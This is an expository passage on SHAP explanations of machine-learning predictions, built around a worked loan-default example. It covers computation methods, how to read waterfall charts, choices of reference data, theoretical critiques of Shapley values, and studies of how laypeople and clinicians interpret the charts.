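An equal split seems natural to many people. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online workers the first disease model and told them that having a fever and a cough raised a patient's risk from the average of 20 to 80. Asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, the workers most often gave half to each. Lundberg and Lee had earlier asked 52 people to share $5 among three men who had taken a quiz and together earned $1 for each question the best scorer got right. The men got five, four and no questions right, for which the Shapley values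 are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival methods. But the participants in both studies knew all the rules of a tiny model. Their answers support the way SHAP divides credit, but are much weaker evidence that people can understand a chart for a model they have never seen.

### Avoiding billions of predictions

Each feature can be present or absent, so d features have 2^d combinations. The loan case has 8 combinations, but a model with 30 features has more than a billion. If the reference data contain 100 cases, each combination needs 100 predictions, so the 30-feature model needs more than 100 billion predictions for a single applicant.

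KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, avoids most of this work by sampling. It works with any model because it only needs to send inputs and record predictions. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a sample of combinations of present and absent features.
2. Fill in the absent features from the reference data and get the model's prediction for each combination.
3. Give each combination a weight that depends on how many features are present.
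4. Find the attributions whose sums fit these predictions best, using weighted linear regression.

The weight of a combination with s features present is:

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

Here C(d, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The formula would give infinite weight to the combination with no features and the one with all of them, so the regression has to match the base value and the actual prediction exactly. Among the rest, the weights are highest when nearly all features are absent or nearly all are present. With 30 features, 60 combinations have just one feature present or just one absent. They carry about a quarter of the total weight of the billion or so combinations, which helps explain why a well-chosen sample can give a good approximation.

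With three features, sampling is unnecessary, and the six middle combinations each get a weight of 1/3. The best fit is exactly 0.275, 0.225 and −0.10, but it still only approximates the model. For someone who differs from the reference applicant only in having a long loan, the fitted sum is 0.30 + 0.275 = 0.575, whereas the model predicts 0.45.

Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its inputs and one using 3 of 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer predictions than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy, but its results are still estimates. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* that sampling adds both variance and bias, so a second run can give the same applicant slightly different bars.

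TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues designed for decision trees and groups of trees, does not need to sample. An applicant's route through a tree depends on only a few features, so many combinations of features end up at the same leaf. TreeSHAP sends all the combinations down the tree at once and tracks the proportion that reaches each leaf. It counts combinations of different sizes separately because the Shapley weights depend on size. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. If 60 of every 100 past applicants went left, the left branch gets a weight of 60%.

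The direct calculation takes time proportional to TL2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features. TreeSHAP takes time proportional to TLD², where D is the maximum depth. Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 input features, in 0.08 seconds. For that model, D² is 100 and 2^M is about 10^30. Because of additivity, the attributions for a sum of trees are the sums of the attributions for each tree, so TreeSHAP can handle the trees one by one. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes a later algorithm that uses polynomial arithmetic to compute the exact values in linear time, without needing more memory.

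According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), calculating SHAP values exactly guarantees that the explanations are consistent and add up to the prediction. This guarantee covers how the prediction is divided, not whether it is accurate, and the values are exact only for the chosen way of filling in absent features.

Some payment companies need explanations within milliseconds, whatever model they use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, trained a second model to produce the attributions directly. This model is fast enough for live transactions, but when zeros stood in for absent features, its top-ranked feature differed from that of a long KernelSHAP run about 10% of the time.

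### Reading a waterfall chart

SHAP's *waterfall plot* shows the attributions for one case as a series of bars, one per feature, each starting where the previous one ended. According to the documentation, the plot starts from the base value at the bottom and reaches the prediction at the top. Red bars show features that raise the prediction and blue bars show those that lower it. SHAP sorts the bars by size, with the largest at the top, and prints the case's value for each feature beside the feature's name.

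| Row, from the top | Bar | Colour | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: long | +0.275 | red | 0.425 | 0.70 |
| Balance: low | +0.225 | red | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| Credit history: clean | −0.10 | blue | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Most people would start reading at the top, where the largest effect is, but the sum starts at the bottom. The points between the bars are running totals, and the order of the bars does not show the order in which the model used the features. For an applicant with a clean history, a low balance and a short loan, the model predicts 0.30, not the running total of 0.425.

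The colours are also easy to misread. Red means that an input raises the model's output, whatever that output is. In a model of default risk, red bars count against the applicant, but in the documentation's example, which predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, they point to a high income.

By default, the chart has at most ten rows, and the software merges the features with the smallest effects into the last one. For a model with 25 features, that row would combine 16 of them. Its bar shows only their total, so if one feature added 0.04 to the risk and another subtracted 0.04, neither would be visible.

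### Probabilities and log-odds

The bars in the loan case are in units of probability, but many real charts use log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For a risk of 0.70, the odds are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 0.85. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds.

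Models often work in log-odds because a sum of many effects can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. XGBoost, a widely used program for building groups of decision trees, adds up the outputs of its trees in log-odds and converts only the total into a probability. By default, SHAP explains the log-odds total.

Even people who use the software have found this confusing. asstergi (2018), who had made a SHAP chart for an XGBoost model, asked on the code-sharing site GitHub why the base value and the output were both outside the range from 0 to 1. Both were log-odds. An applicant would be even less likely to work this out, and might read an output of 0.85 as an 85% risk of default when the model had estimated 70%.

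The table shows the loan case in both units. The second column requires converting all eight predictions into log-odds and repeating the hand calculation.

| Item | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Long loan (L) | +0.275 | +1.21 |
| Low balance (C) | +0.225 | +0.99 |
| Clean credit history (H) | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Prediction | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The two columns describe the same prediction, but the bars can't be converted one at a time, because the effect of a change in log-odds on the probability depends on the starting risk. An increase of 1.21 in log-odds raises a risk of 0.30 to 0.59, but a risk of 0.90 only to 0.97. The relative sizes of the bars can also change. The bar for the clean history is 36% as long as the bar for the long loan when both are measured in probability, and 42% as long when they are measured in log-odds.

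Negative totals can also be misread. The lender refuses applicants whose risk is above 0.40, which is about −0.41 in log-odds. An applicant with a risk of 0.45 has log-odds of −0.20, so the lender refuses her. A loan officer who assumed that a negative total meant a safe borrower would approve her by mistake.

Software developers can avoid this problem with a setting for tree models, described in the SHAP reference documentation, that makes the values add up to the probability. This is probably the better choice for a loan officer or an applicant, because the chart then ends at the score they have already seen.

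### What the bars convey

Whatever the unit, the sign of a bar shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, averaged over the different orders. This can reveal odd behaviour in a model. In the documentation's income example, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers a person's predicted chance of earning more than $50,000, though most people would expect investment profits to raise it. The chart doesn't show why this happens, but an analyst can see which feature to investigate.

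The lengths of the bars show the relative size of the effects. In the loan case, the long loan added about 22% more to the predicted risk than the low balance did. Expressing each bar as a percentage of the whole gap is less helpful. The long loan accounts for 69% of the 0.40, the low balance for 56% and the clean history for −25%. These add up to 100%, but someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that everything else accounted for less than a third.

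The attributions are also complete. Together, the bars add up to the full difference between the prediction and the base value, which leaves nothing for an unlisted input to explain. A reader has no similar way to check whether a short rationale that names two main reasons has left others out.

The bars also differ between the two kinds of applicant who score 0.30. The one with a healthy balance and a blemished history is identical to the reference applicant, so all her attributions are zero. For the one with a low balance and a clean history, the balance adds 0.10 and the history subtracts 0.10, so the loan officer can see that this score depends partly on the balance.

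## What a SHAP attribution does not tell the reader

A loan applicant who sees a SHAP chart is likely to ask how she can get the loan, why the lender refused her, or what makes people default. She can easily read the bars as answers to these questions, and some of those answers would be wrong.

### Subtracting a bar from the score

For someone with a short loan, a low balance and a clean history, the model predicts a risk of 0.30. This is below the lender's limit of 0.40, so the lender would approve the loan. But the applicant's bar for the long loan is +0.275, so she might reasonably expect that asking for a short loan would lower her risk by only that much, from 0.70 to 0.425. That is still above the limit, so she might not bother to reapply.

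| Change to the application | Risk after subtracting the bars | Model's prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short loan | 0.425 | 0.30 | approve |
| Healthy balance | 0.475 | 0.35 | approve |
| Short loan and healthy balance | 0.20 | 0.20 | approve |
| Blemished credit history | 0.80 | 0.80 | refuse |

The errors come from the interaction between the loan and the balance. SHAP puts half of the extra 0.25 in each of their bars, but changing either the loan or the balance would remove all of it. Subtracting the bars works for the credit history, which doesn't interact with anything, and for changing the loan and balance together, because their two bars contain all of the extra risk. An applicant who relied on the chart would therefore think she had to change both, when either would be enough.

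A long loan also does not add exactly 0.275 for any applicant, as that figure is the average of 0.15 and 0.40. The statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman have made a similar criticism of Shapley values as measures of a variable's importance across a whole dataset. According to the summary in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), they argue that the values are such complicated weighted averages that their sizes do not correspond to anything tangible, such as a feature's effect within the model.

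A chart could show the interaction as a separate bar, but there is more than one way to calculate it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) names seven methods that give credit to both single features and groups of features. The chart would also grow quickly, since 20 features make 190 pairs. It would be simpler for the lender to run the model twice more, once with a short loan and once with a healthy balance, and tell the applicant the results.

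### Changing the reference applicant

Suppose the lender chose a reference applicant with a low balance instead of a healthy one, but kept the short loan and blemished history. An "absent" balance would then be low, like the applicant's own, so balance could not affect the prediction. A long loan would add 0.40 whether the history was clean or blemished.

| Item | Reference has a healthy balance | Reference has a low balance | One reference applicant of each kind |
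|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Long loan (L) | +0.275 | +0.40 | +0.3375 |
| Low balance (C) | +0.225 | 0 | +0.1125 |
| Clean credit history (H) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Prediction | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Neither the model nor the applicant has changed, but one of her two reasons for refusal has disappeared. All three columns are correct, because each compares her with different people. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) notes that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead.

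The size of a SHAP attribution depends on the comparison group. Molnar's post on this in *Mindful Modeler*, a machine learning newsletter, is subtitled "why height doesn't matter in the NBA". A basketball player's height would explain much of a prediction that he plays professionally if he is compared with the general population, but very little if he is compared with other professionals, who are nearly all tall.

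The lender chooses the reference data, but a waterfall chart shows only the base value computed from it. An applicant who saw the chart with the low-balance reference would not learn that a healthy balance would have got her the loan, or that different reference data would have given her another reason to contest.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in absent features. Some use a fixed reference, such as all zeros or each feature's average. Others sample past cases, or only past cases for which the model gave a particular output. A refused applicant might find this last kind most useful if the lender compared her with people it had approved. The eight versions formed groups with similar feature rankings, but the rankings from the all-zeros reference did not match those from versions that sampled past cases.

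### True to the model or true to the data

When the reference data contain many cases, the lender also has to choose which cases supply the value of an absent feature. Marginal SHAP values use all of them, while conditional SHAP values use only those that match the applicant on the features that are present. For a retired applicant of 67, the marginal version might combine her age with a 30-year-old's salary, but the conditional version would use the income of another 67-year-old.

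In symbols, f is the model, x_S the applicant's values for the features in S, and X_R the reference values for the rest. E stands for the average over the reference data:

Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

The two versions differ when features are correlated. The following loan model is adapted from a small example by Janzing and colleagues. It outputs 1 for a long loan and 0 for a short one, and does not use the loan's purpose. Half of the reference applicants want a long loan, and they are exactly the ones buying a house. The table shows the attributions for one of these house buyers.

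| Item | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long loan | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Buying a house | 0 | +0.25 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to an input that the model never uses, because anyone who knows that the applicant is buying a house can infer that her loan is long. This does not violate the dummy property, which gives zero to a player who adds nothing, because knowing about the house changes the payoff in the conditional game. Shapley's properties apply to the game that SHAP constructs from the model, not to the model itself. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* therefore proposes a set of axioms about the model.

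Janzing and colleagues favour the marginal version. They treat the inputs as causes of the output, so finding the effect of one input means setting it by hand and leaving the others alone. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation that was easier to compute. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the marginal version is the correct method, and researchers who tried to bring it closer to Lundberg and Lee's definition made it worse.

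The marginal version can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model has no training data on such people, so some of the predictions used to calculate the attributions may be arbitrary.

Other critics had concluded that having two versions was a fundamental problem for using Shapley values at all. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each version suits a different purpose. They recommended the marginal version for explaining a particular model, as when a bank explains a loan refusal, and the conditional version for learning about the world from data.

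They tested the first recommendation on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, with a logistic regression model that predicted default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, set up to ten of them to the average in that order, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature moves to the average. The features also included age, which no applicant can change.

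For the second recommendation, Chen and colleagues took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to use only one gene from each correlated group. The conditional version spread the credit across each group, so its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

The conditional version could also help reveal a proxy, an input that stands in for something the model is not supposed to use. In another of their examples, a model predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. The conditional version gave some credit to body mass index, which the model did not use but was correlated with its inputs. A bank might similarly leave age out of its model but include pension income. A retired woman who suspected that her age had counted against her would learn nothing from a marginal value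 of zero for age, but a conditional value might help show that the model was using a proxy for it. Chen and colleagues add that simpler methods, such as looking for correlations, can also find proxies.

The right way to turn a model into a game is still disputed, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which compares both versions on predictions from American census data. For an applicant who wants to know what the lender's model did with her application, the marginal version is probably the better choice, as long as the lender checks that it does not depend too much on impossible cases.

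### Causes of a score and causes of default

The attribution "low balance: +0.225" does not show whether low balances make people default. Losing a job can both empty someone's account and make them default, so the low balance may be only a sign of trouble. If an applicant borrowed money from a relative for a week to make her balance look healthy, the model's estimate would fall from 0.70 to 0.35, and the lender would approve her. But she would be no more likely to repay, and she would have another debt.

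Janzing and colleagues state that their causal argument covers only the inputs and output of an algorithm. Outside the algorithm, the thing a model predicts may cause its inputs. For example, an infection causes a fever, and a model may use the fever to predict the infection. The fever could then have a large SHAP attribution, although lowering it would not cure the patient.

If the lender does not record whether applicants have secure jobs, the SHAP chart will have no bar for job security, however strongly it affects repayment.

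Correlated inputs make it even harder to learn about causes from a chart. Suppose the lender also records how often each applicant is overdrawn, which carries almost the same information as the balance. One model might use the balance and ignore the overdrafts, while another does the opposite, and the two could be equally accurate. With marginal SHAP values, a lender using the first model would tell an applicant "low balance", while a lender using the second would tell the same applicant "frequent overdrafts". Neither chart would be evidence about which of the two inputs leads to default, if either does.

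Some researchers build causal assumptions into the calculation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a diagram of which inputs affect which others. If losing a job lowers the balance and both are inputs, the job loss also gets credit for its effect through the balance. If two inputs are correlated only because they share a cause, the method gives the same result as marginal values. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measures of feature importance need causal context.

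Getting the causal diagram right is difficult. A lender may not know whether overdrafts lead to low balances or the other way round, and the attributions depend on its answer. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal versions out of their comparison, partly because these versions require assumptions that often do not suit systems that must respond quickly. Even with a correct diagram, the method divides the model's prediction among its inputs, so an applicant could not use it to find out what would make her more likely to repay.

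### Important features with a bar of zero

With the low-balance reference applicant, the applicant's balance gets a bar of zero only because the two balances are the same. A healthy balance would still lower the risk from 0.70 to 0.35 and change the decision.

A feature can also have a SHAP value of zero because its effects cancel out. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs, here called A and B. The outputs are arbitrary numbers, and the four combinations of inputs are equally common in the reference data.

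| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| no | no | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the first row. If A is "yes", the output is 1 whatever B is, so only a change in A can change the output. But SHAP gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 0.25.

The average output is 0.75. If A is fixed at "yes" first, the average rises to 1, an effect of +0.25. If B is fixed first, the average rises to 1.25, and fixing A then lowers it to 1, an effect of −0.25. A's two effects average to zero. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.25. The result depends heavily on the two rows where A is "no", which do not describe the case.

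*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. It gives cases in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value, a relevant feature has a value of zero, or both occur together. It also gives cases in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. These are exact Shapley values, so better approximations would not help. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs, there are yes-or-no functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The proof does not show how often this happens in the models that lenders use.

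One possible defence is that relevance and SHAP values measure different things, and the loan case gives this some support. A long loan and a low balance guarantee refusal, since the risk is 0.70 with a clean credit history and 0.80 with a blemished one. The credit history is therefore irrelevant to the refusal by this definition, yet its bar is −0.10. That bar does not seem misleading, because the clean history did lower the score, though not enough to change the decision.

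*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defence because a feature that is crucial to a prediction can still get a SHAP value of zero. This argument is convincing for Létoffé's example, where A alone determines the output under either measure of importance, but less convincing for the credit history, where the answer depends on whether the applicant is asking about her score or about the refusal.

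The critics still use Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the failures to the characteristic function, the rule v(S) that assigns a payoff to each set of features, and proposes simple changes to the SHAP software. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that people should stop using existing SHAP scores where rigour is essential, but it keeps the Shapley formula and uses a new characteristic function. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva calls a further version nuSHAP.

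In the loan case, suppose a set of features has a payoff of 1 if it guarantees refusal and 0 otherwise. The Shapley formula then gives 0.5 each to the long loan and the low balance, and zero to the credit history. These values explain the decision well, but they leave out the effect of the clean history on the score. Such functions can also take a lot of computation. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* finds that its proposed functions are at least as hard to compute as those in earlier work.

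### Why a bar does not show which way to move

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result, which covers every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency property. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have on its own.

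The problem appears even in a model with one input. Suppose two lenders predict risk only from the length of the loan in years, and both use a five-year loan as the reference.

| Length of loan | First lender's model | Second lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (reference) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 years | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 10 years (applicant) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both models give the ten-year loan term a SHAP value of +0.40. Shortening the loan to nine years would lower the applicant's predicted risk under the first lender's model and raise it under the second's, so she could not tell from the SHAP value whether a shorter loan would lower her risk.

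The theorem extends this to any bar. For every attribution and every pattern of behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that has both. This is because the attribution also depends on reference cases far from the applicant, so the model can vary there until the bar has any chosen length. Someone who uses only the bar to test whether the risk would rise or fall therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance. In the notation of statistical tests:

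specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, sensitivity is how reliably the test detects one kind of behaviour, such as decreasing risk, and specificity is how reliably it detects the other. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary within a range around the applicant's value, with some of the reference data outside that range. The class of possible models must also include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and it does not directly cover the loan case, which has three yes-or-no features.

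The guarantee is also about the worst case. SHAP might be much more reliable on a real lender's model than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested it on neural networks, using five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether its SHAP value predicted which direction would raise the output. They also used SHAP to try to identify the features to which the model was sensitive. In almost all of these tests, SHAP did little better than chance. Simpler methods that use only small changes around a case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

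People use SHAP values to predict the effect of small changes, although it could be argued that the values compare a case with the reference data and were never meant for this purpose. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

They recommend deciding on the exact question and then querying the model directly. For a model with ten features whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 predictions are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the features shifts the output by more than 1%. An applicant asking about one particular shorter loan needs only one prediction.

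Another option is to compute attributions for groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this, and proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. In the loan case, one bar of +0.50 for the loan and balance together would correctly show the effect of changing both, but it would not show the applicant that changing one is enough.

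### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists can choose between many attribution methods, which often give conflicting results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they had encountered such conflicts in their everyday work. This suggests that the problem is common, although the figure does not measure how often two methods disagree about the same prediction.

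The loan case shows that different methods can give different results even when the calculations are correct. The simplest alternatives to SHAP are to start with the reference applicant and change one feature to the actual applicant's value, or to start with the actual applicant and change one feature to the reference value.

| Feature | Change the reference applicant | Change the actual applicant back | SHAP |
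|---|---|---|---|
| Long loan (L) | +0.15 | +0.40 | +0.275 |
| Low balance (C) | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.225 |
| Clean credit history (H) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Only the SHAP values add up to the gap of 0.40 between the two applicants. But the middle column correctly shows what an applicant would gain by changing one thing. The first column gives the low balance no more weight than the clean history, which would be a strange thing to tell this applicant.

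*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addresses the conflict by training a model so that different explanation methods agree. This may make models easier to explain, but it could also hide disagreement that would be a useful warning, since two methods can agree and both be wrong for the question at hand. A lender would do better to decide which question the applicant needs answered and choose a method that answers it.

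### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes, which are models that are secret or too complicated for a person to follow, is likely to perpetuate bad practice. For high-risk decisions, she thinks developers should instead build interpretable models, which people can understand directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

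The lender could follow this advice easily, because its model fits on a short scorecard.

| Item | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 |
| Long loan | +0.15 |
| Low balance | +0.10 |
| Long loan and low balance together | +0.25 more |
| Clean credit history | −0.10 |

These five numbers reproduce all eight of the model's predictions. The applicant can add up her own score of 0.70 and work out that a short loan would lower it to 0.30. She does not need a reference applicant, and she can see the interaction, which averaging would hide.

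Most models have far more inputs, so the main question is whether an interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether black boxes are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions and criticizes most people for never trying to build an alternative. Its cautionary example is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's secret model. But one case cannot show how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose elsewhere. Given this uncertainty, Rudin's rule puts the burden of proof on the lender, who could find it nearly impossible to prove that no good interpretable model exists.

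Peters (2024) suggests in *Living with Uncertainty* that requiring full transparency from AI before trusting its results in science may be excessive. Peters is not replying directly to Rudin, and the argument applies less well to loans, because scientists can often check a result with another experiment, while a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid.

A stronger objection is that a simple model can still confuse its readers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* notes that experiments with interpretable models have had some counterintuitive results, and a scorecard with 40 lines and a dozen interactions might be no easier for an applicant to understand than a SHAP chart. The scorecard would also show her exactly how much a low balance adds to her score, but not whether low balances cause people to default.

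## How non-experts and professionals read SHAP charts

A SHAP chart leaves room for several mistakes, but only experiments can show how often people make them.

### Building a general picture from single loans

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked people to imagine lending money through a website. Most participants had no practical experience of AI. A random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, and participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet-like table. Cells were red if the feature raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger SHAP values. Pointing at a cell showed its SHAP value. The base value was 32%, and for one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load more loans, or invent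 a borrower and see the model's prediction.

In one version of the study, a moderator guided 40 people through the tasks by video call. In the other, 107 people worked alone online. After each task, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the features, 4 meant they knew which features mattered more, and 7 meant they knew the effect of each value and how the features might interact.

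| Task just completed | Guided group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Explored the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicted the model's output for new loans | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group rated themselves 4.33 before seeing any explanation. Their rating rose significantly after they explored the SHAP values, but they had also spent longer with the predictions by then, which could account for part of the increase.

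In six of the test's eight questions, participants chose which of five risk bands the model would put a borrower in. In the other two, they picked the highest- or lowest-risk borrower out of three. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The guided group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, only about one question better than chance. All participants saw SHAP values, so it is unclear how much the values contributed to this small gain.

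Chromik and colleagues see this as a case of the illusion of explanatory depth, a term the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil introduced for people's tendency to overestimate how well they can explain things. People also have this illusion about everyday objects such as bicycles, and it often weakens when they have to write an explanation.

The fall in ratings after the test results is weak evidence for the illusion, because most people would lower their rating after learning they got three of eight questions right. The guided group's earlier fall is stronger evidence, because almost half of them lowered their rating after writing their account of the model, before getting any feedback. The online group's ratings barely changed at that point. That group had spent less time writing, and had explored the SHAP values for 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 minutes in the guided group. Chromik and colleagues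 conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who are willing to put in the effort.

Six of the guided participants also thought aloud. They looked for patterns in the colours and tried to turn them into rules. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then found a borrower who broke the rule. Another remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, but missed that gender also played a part. Some assumed that increasing a feature would always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it did not. All six realised that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much.

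Single cases are hard to generalise from. In the lender's model, the bar for a long loan is +0.275 for the refused applicant, who has a low balance and a clean history, but only +0.15 for someone with a healthy balance and a blemished history. A loan officer who had seen only one of these charts could easily form a rule that was wrong for the other borrower. With three features, a few more charts might be enough for her to correct it. Chromik and colleagues' participants had seven features, and could look at as many loans as they liked within about ten minutes.

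Technical training does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used interpretability tools. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary, even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. People in these roles would normally be responsible for checking a model before a loan officer saw its output. The tools seemed to encourage quick judgements instead of careful analysis.

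### What clinicians say about the bars

Doctors and nurses usually respond well to SHAP charts. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German professionals who treat heart disease, most of them cardiologists. Each saw a random forest's prediction of the same patient's risk of acute deterioration from heart failure, based on seven laboratory values. They were also shown three explanations: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a rule showing which two laboratory values were enough for the model to predict a high risk. The interviewers briefly explained how to read each one.

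One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Several others found the axis labels and units unclear, and seven of the 15 were confused at some point about what the values meant. After a short explanation, most called the chart intuitive. They liked the colours and the quick overview, and 12 of the 15 ranked SHAP first. By comparison, six people initially misread the three rows of counterfactuals as measurements over time.

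The interviews did not test whether participants read the chart correctly, and some comments suggest that they read too much into it. When Haas and colleagues asked what the chart conveyed about the reliability or accuracy of the prediction, nine participants answered positively. But the bars add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong, so they do not show how reliable it is. Participants may have meant that they could compare the bars with their medical knowledge. One said that the most important laboratory value was the one they would have guessed. Such a comparison can expose an odd prediction, but a wrong prediction can also come with familiar reasons.

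Some clinicians were also quick to apply the model's explanation to the patient's care. One cardiologist would consider the SHAP chart when deciding on doses of medication and use it to investigate problems such as anaemia. Investigating is sensible, but the chart does not show that treating the anaemia would make the patient safer. Participants were more alert to the mistake of inferring a treatment benefit when they looked at the counterfactuals. One warned that a doctor might give a transfusion just because the table showed a lower risk with more haemoglobin. The same warning applies to a red SHAP bar for low haemoglobin, although the bar does not state the treatment change that someone might wrongly infer from it.

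Participants also wanted the chart to show the normal range for each laboratory value and how the values had changed over time. One cardiologist found a risk of 83% of little use without knowing whether it had recently risen. A SHAP chart for a single prediction does not show this, even to a reader who understands every bar.

In a larger comparison, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. A neural network had flagged five synthetic patients as being at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, participants rated attributions, a counterfactual and a rule, shown in random order. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which, like SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs relative to a baseline but calculates the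 shares differently, so the results are only indirect evidence about SHAP.

The first three rows of the table are average ratings on a scale from −2 to +2. The last row is the average number of changes participants made to their own list of the five most important signs of risk.

| Measure | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
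| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did significantly better than both alternatives on all four measures, but the differences were small. When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end of the survey, attributions no longer had a significant lead on trust or on either kind of understanding.

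Changes to the list are the only measure of behaviour, and they probably favour attributions because participants had to rank features, which a list of attributions already does. The attribution displays also included five to seven features, compared with three to five for the counterfactuals. More importantly, there was no correct list to compare the answers with, so a change could have been for better or worse. Brown and colleagues show that clinicians like attributions and take notice of them, but not that clinicians understand attributions better than other explanations.

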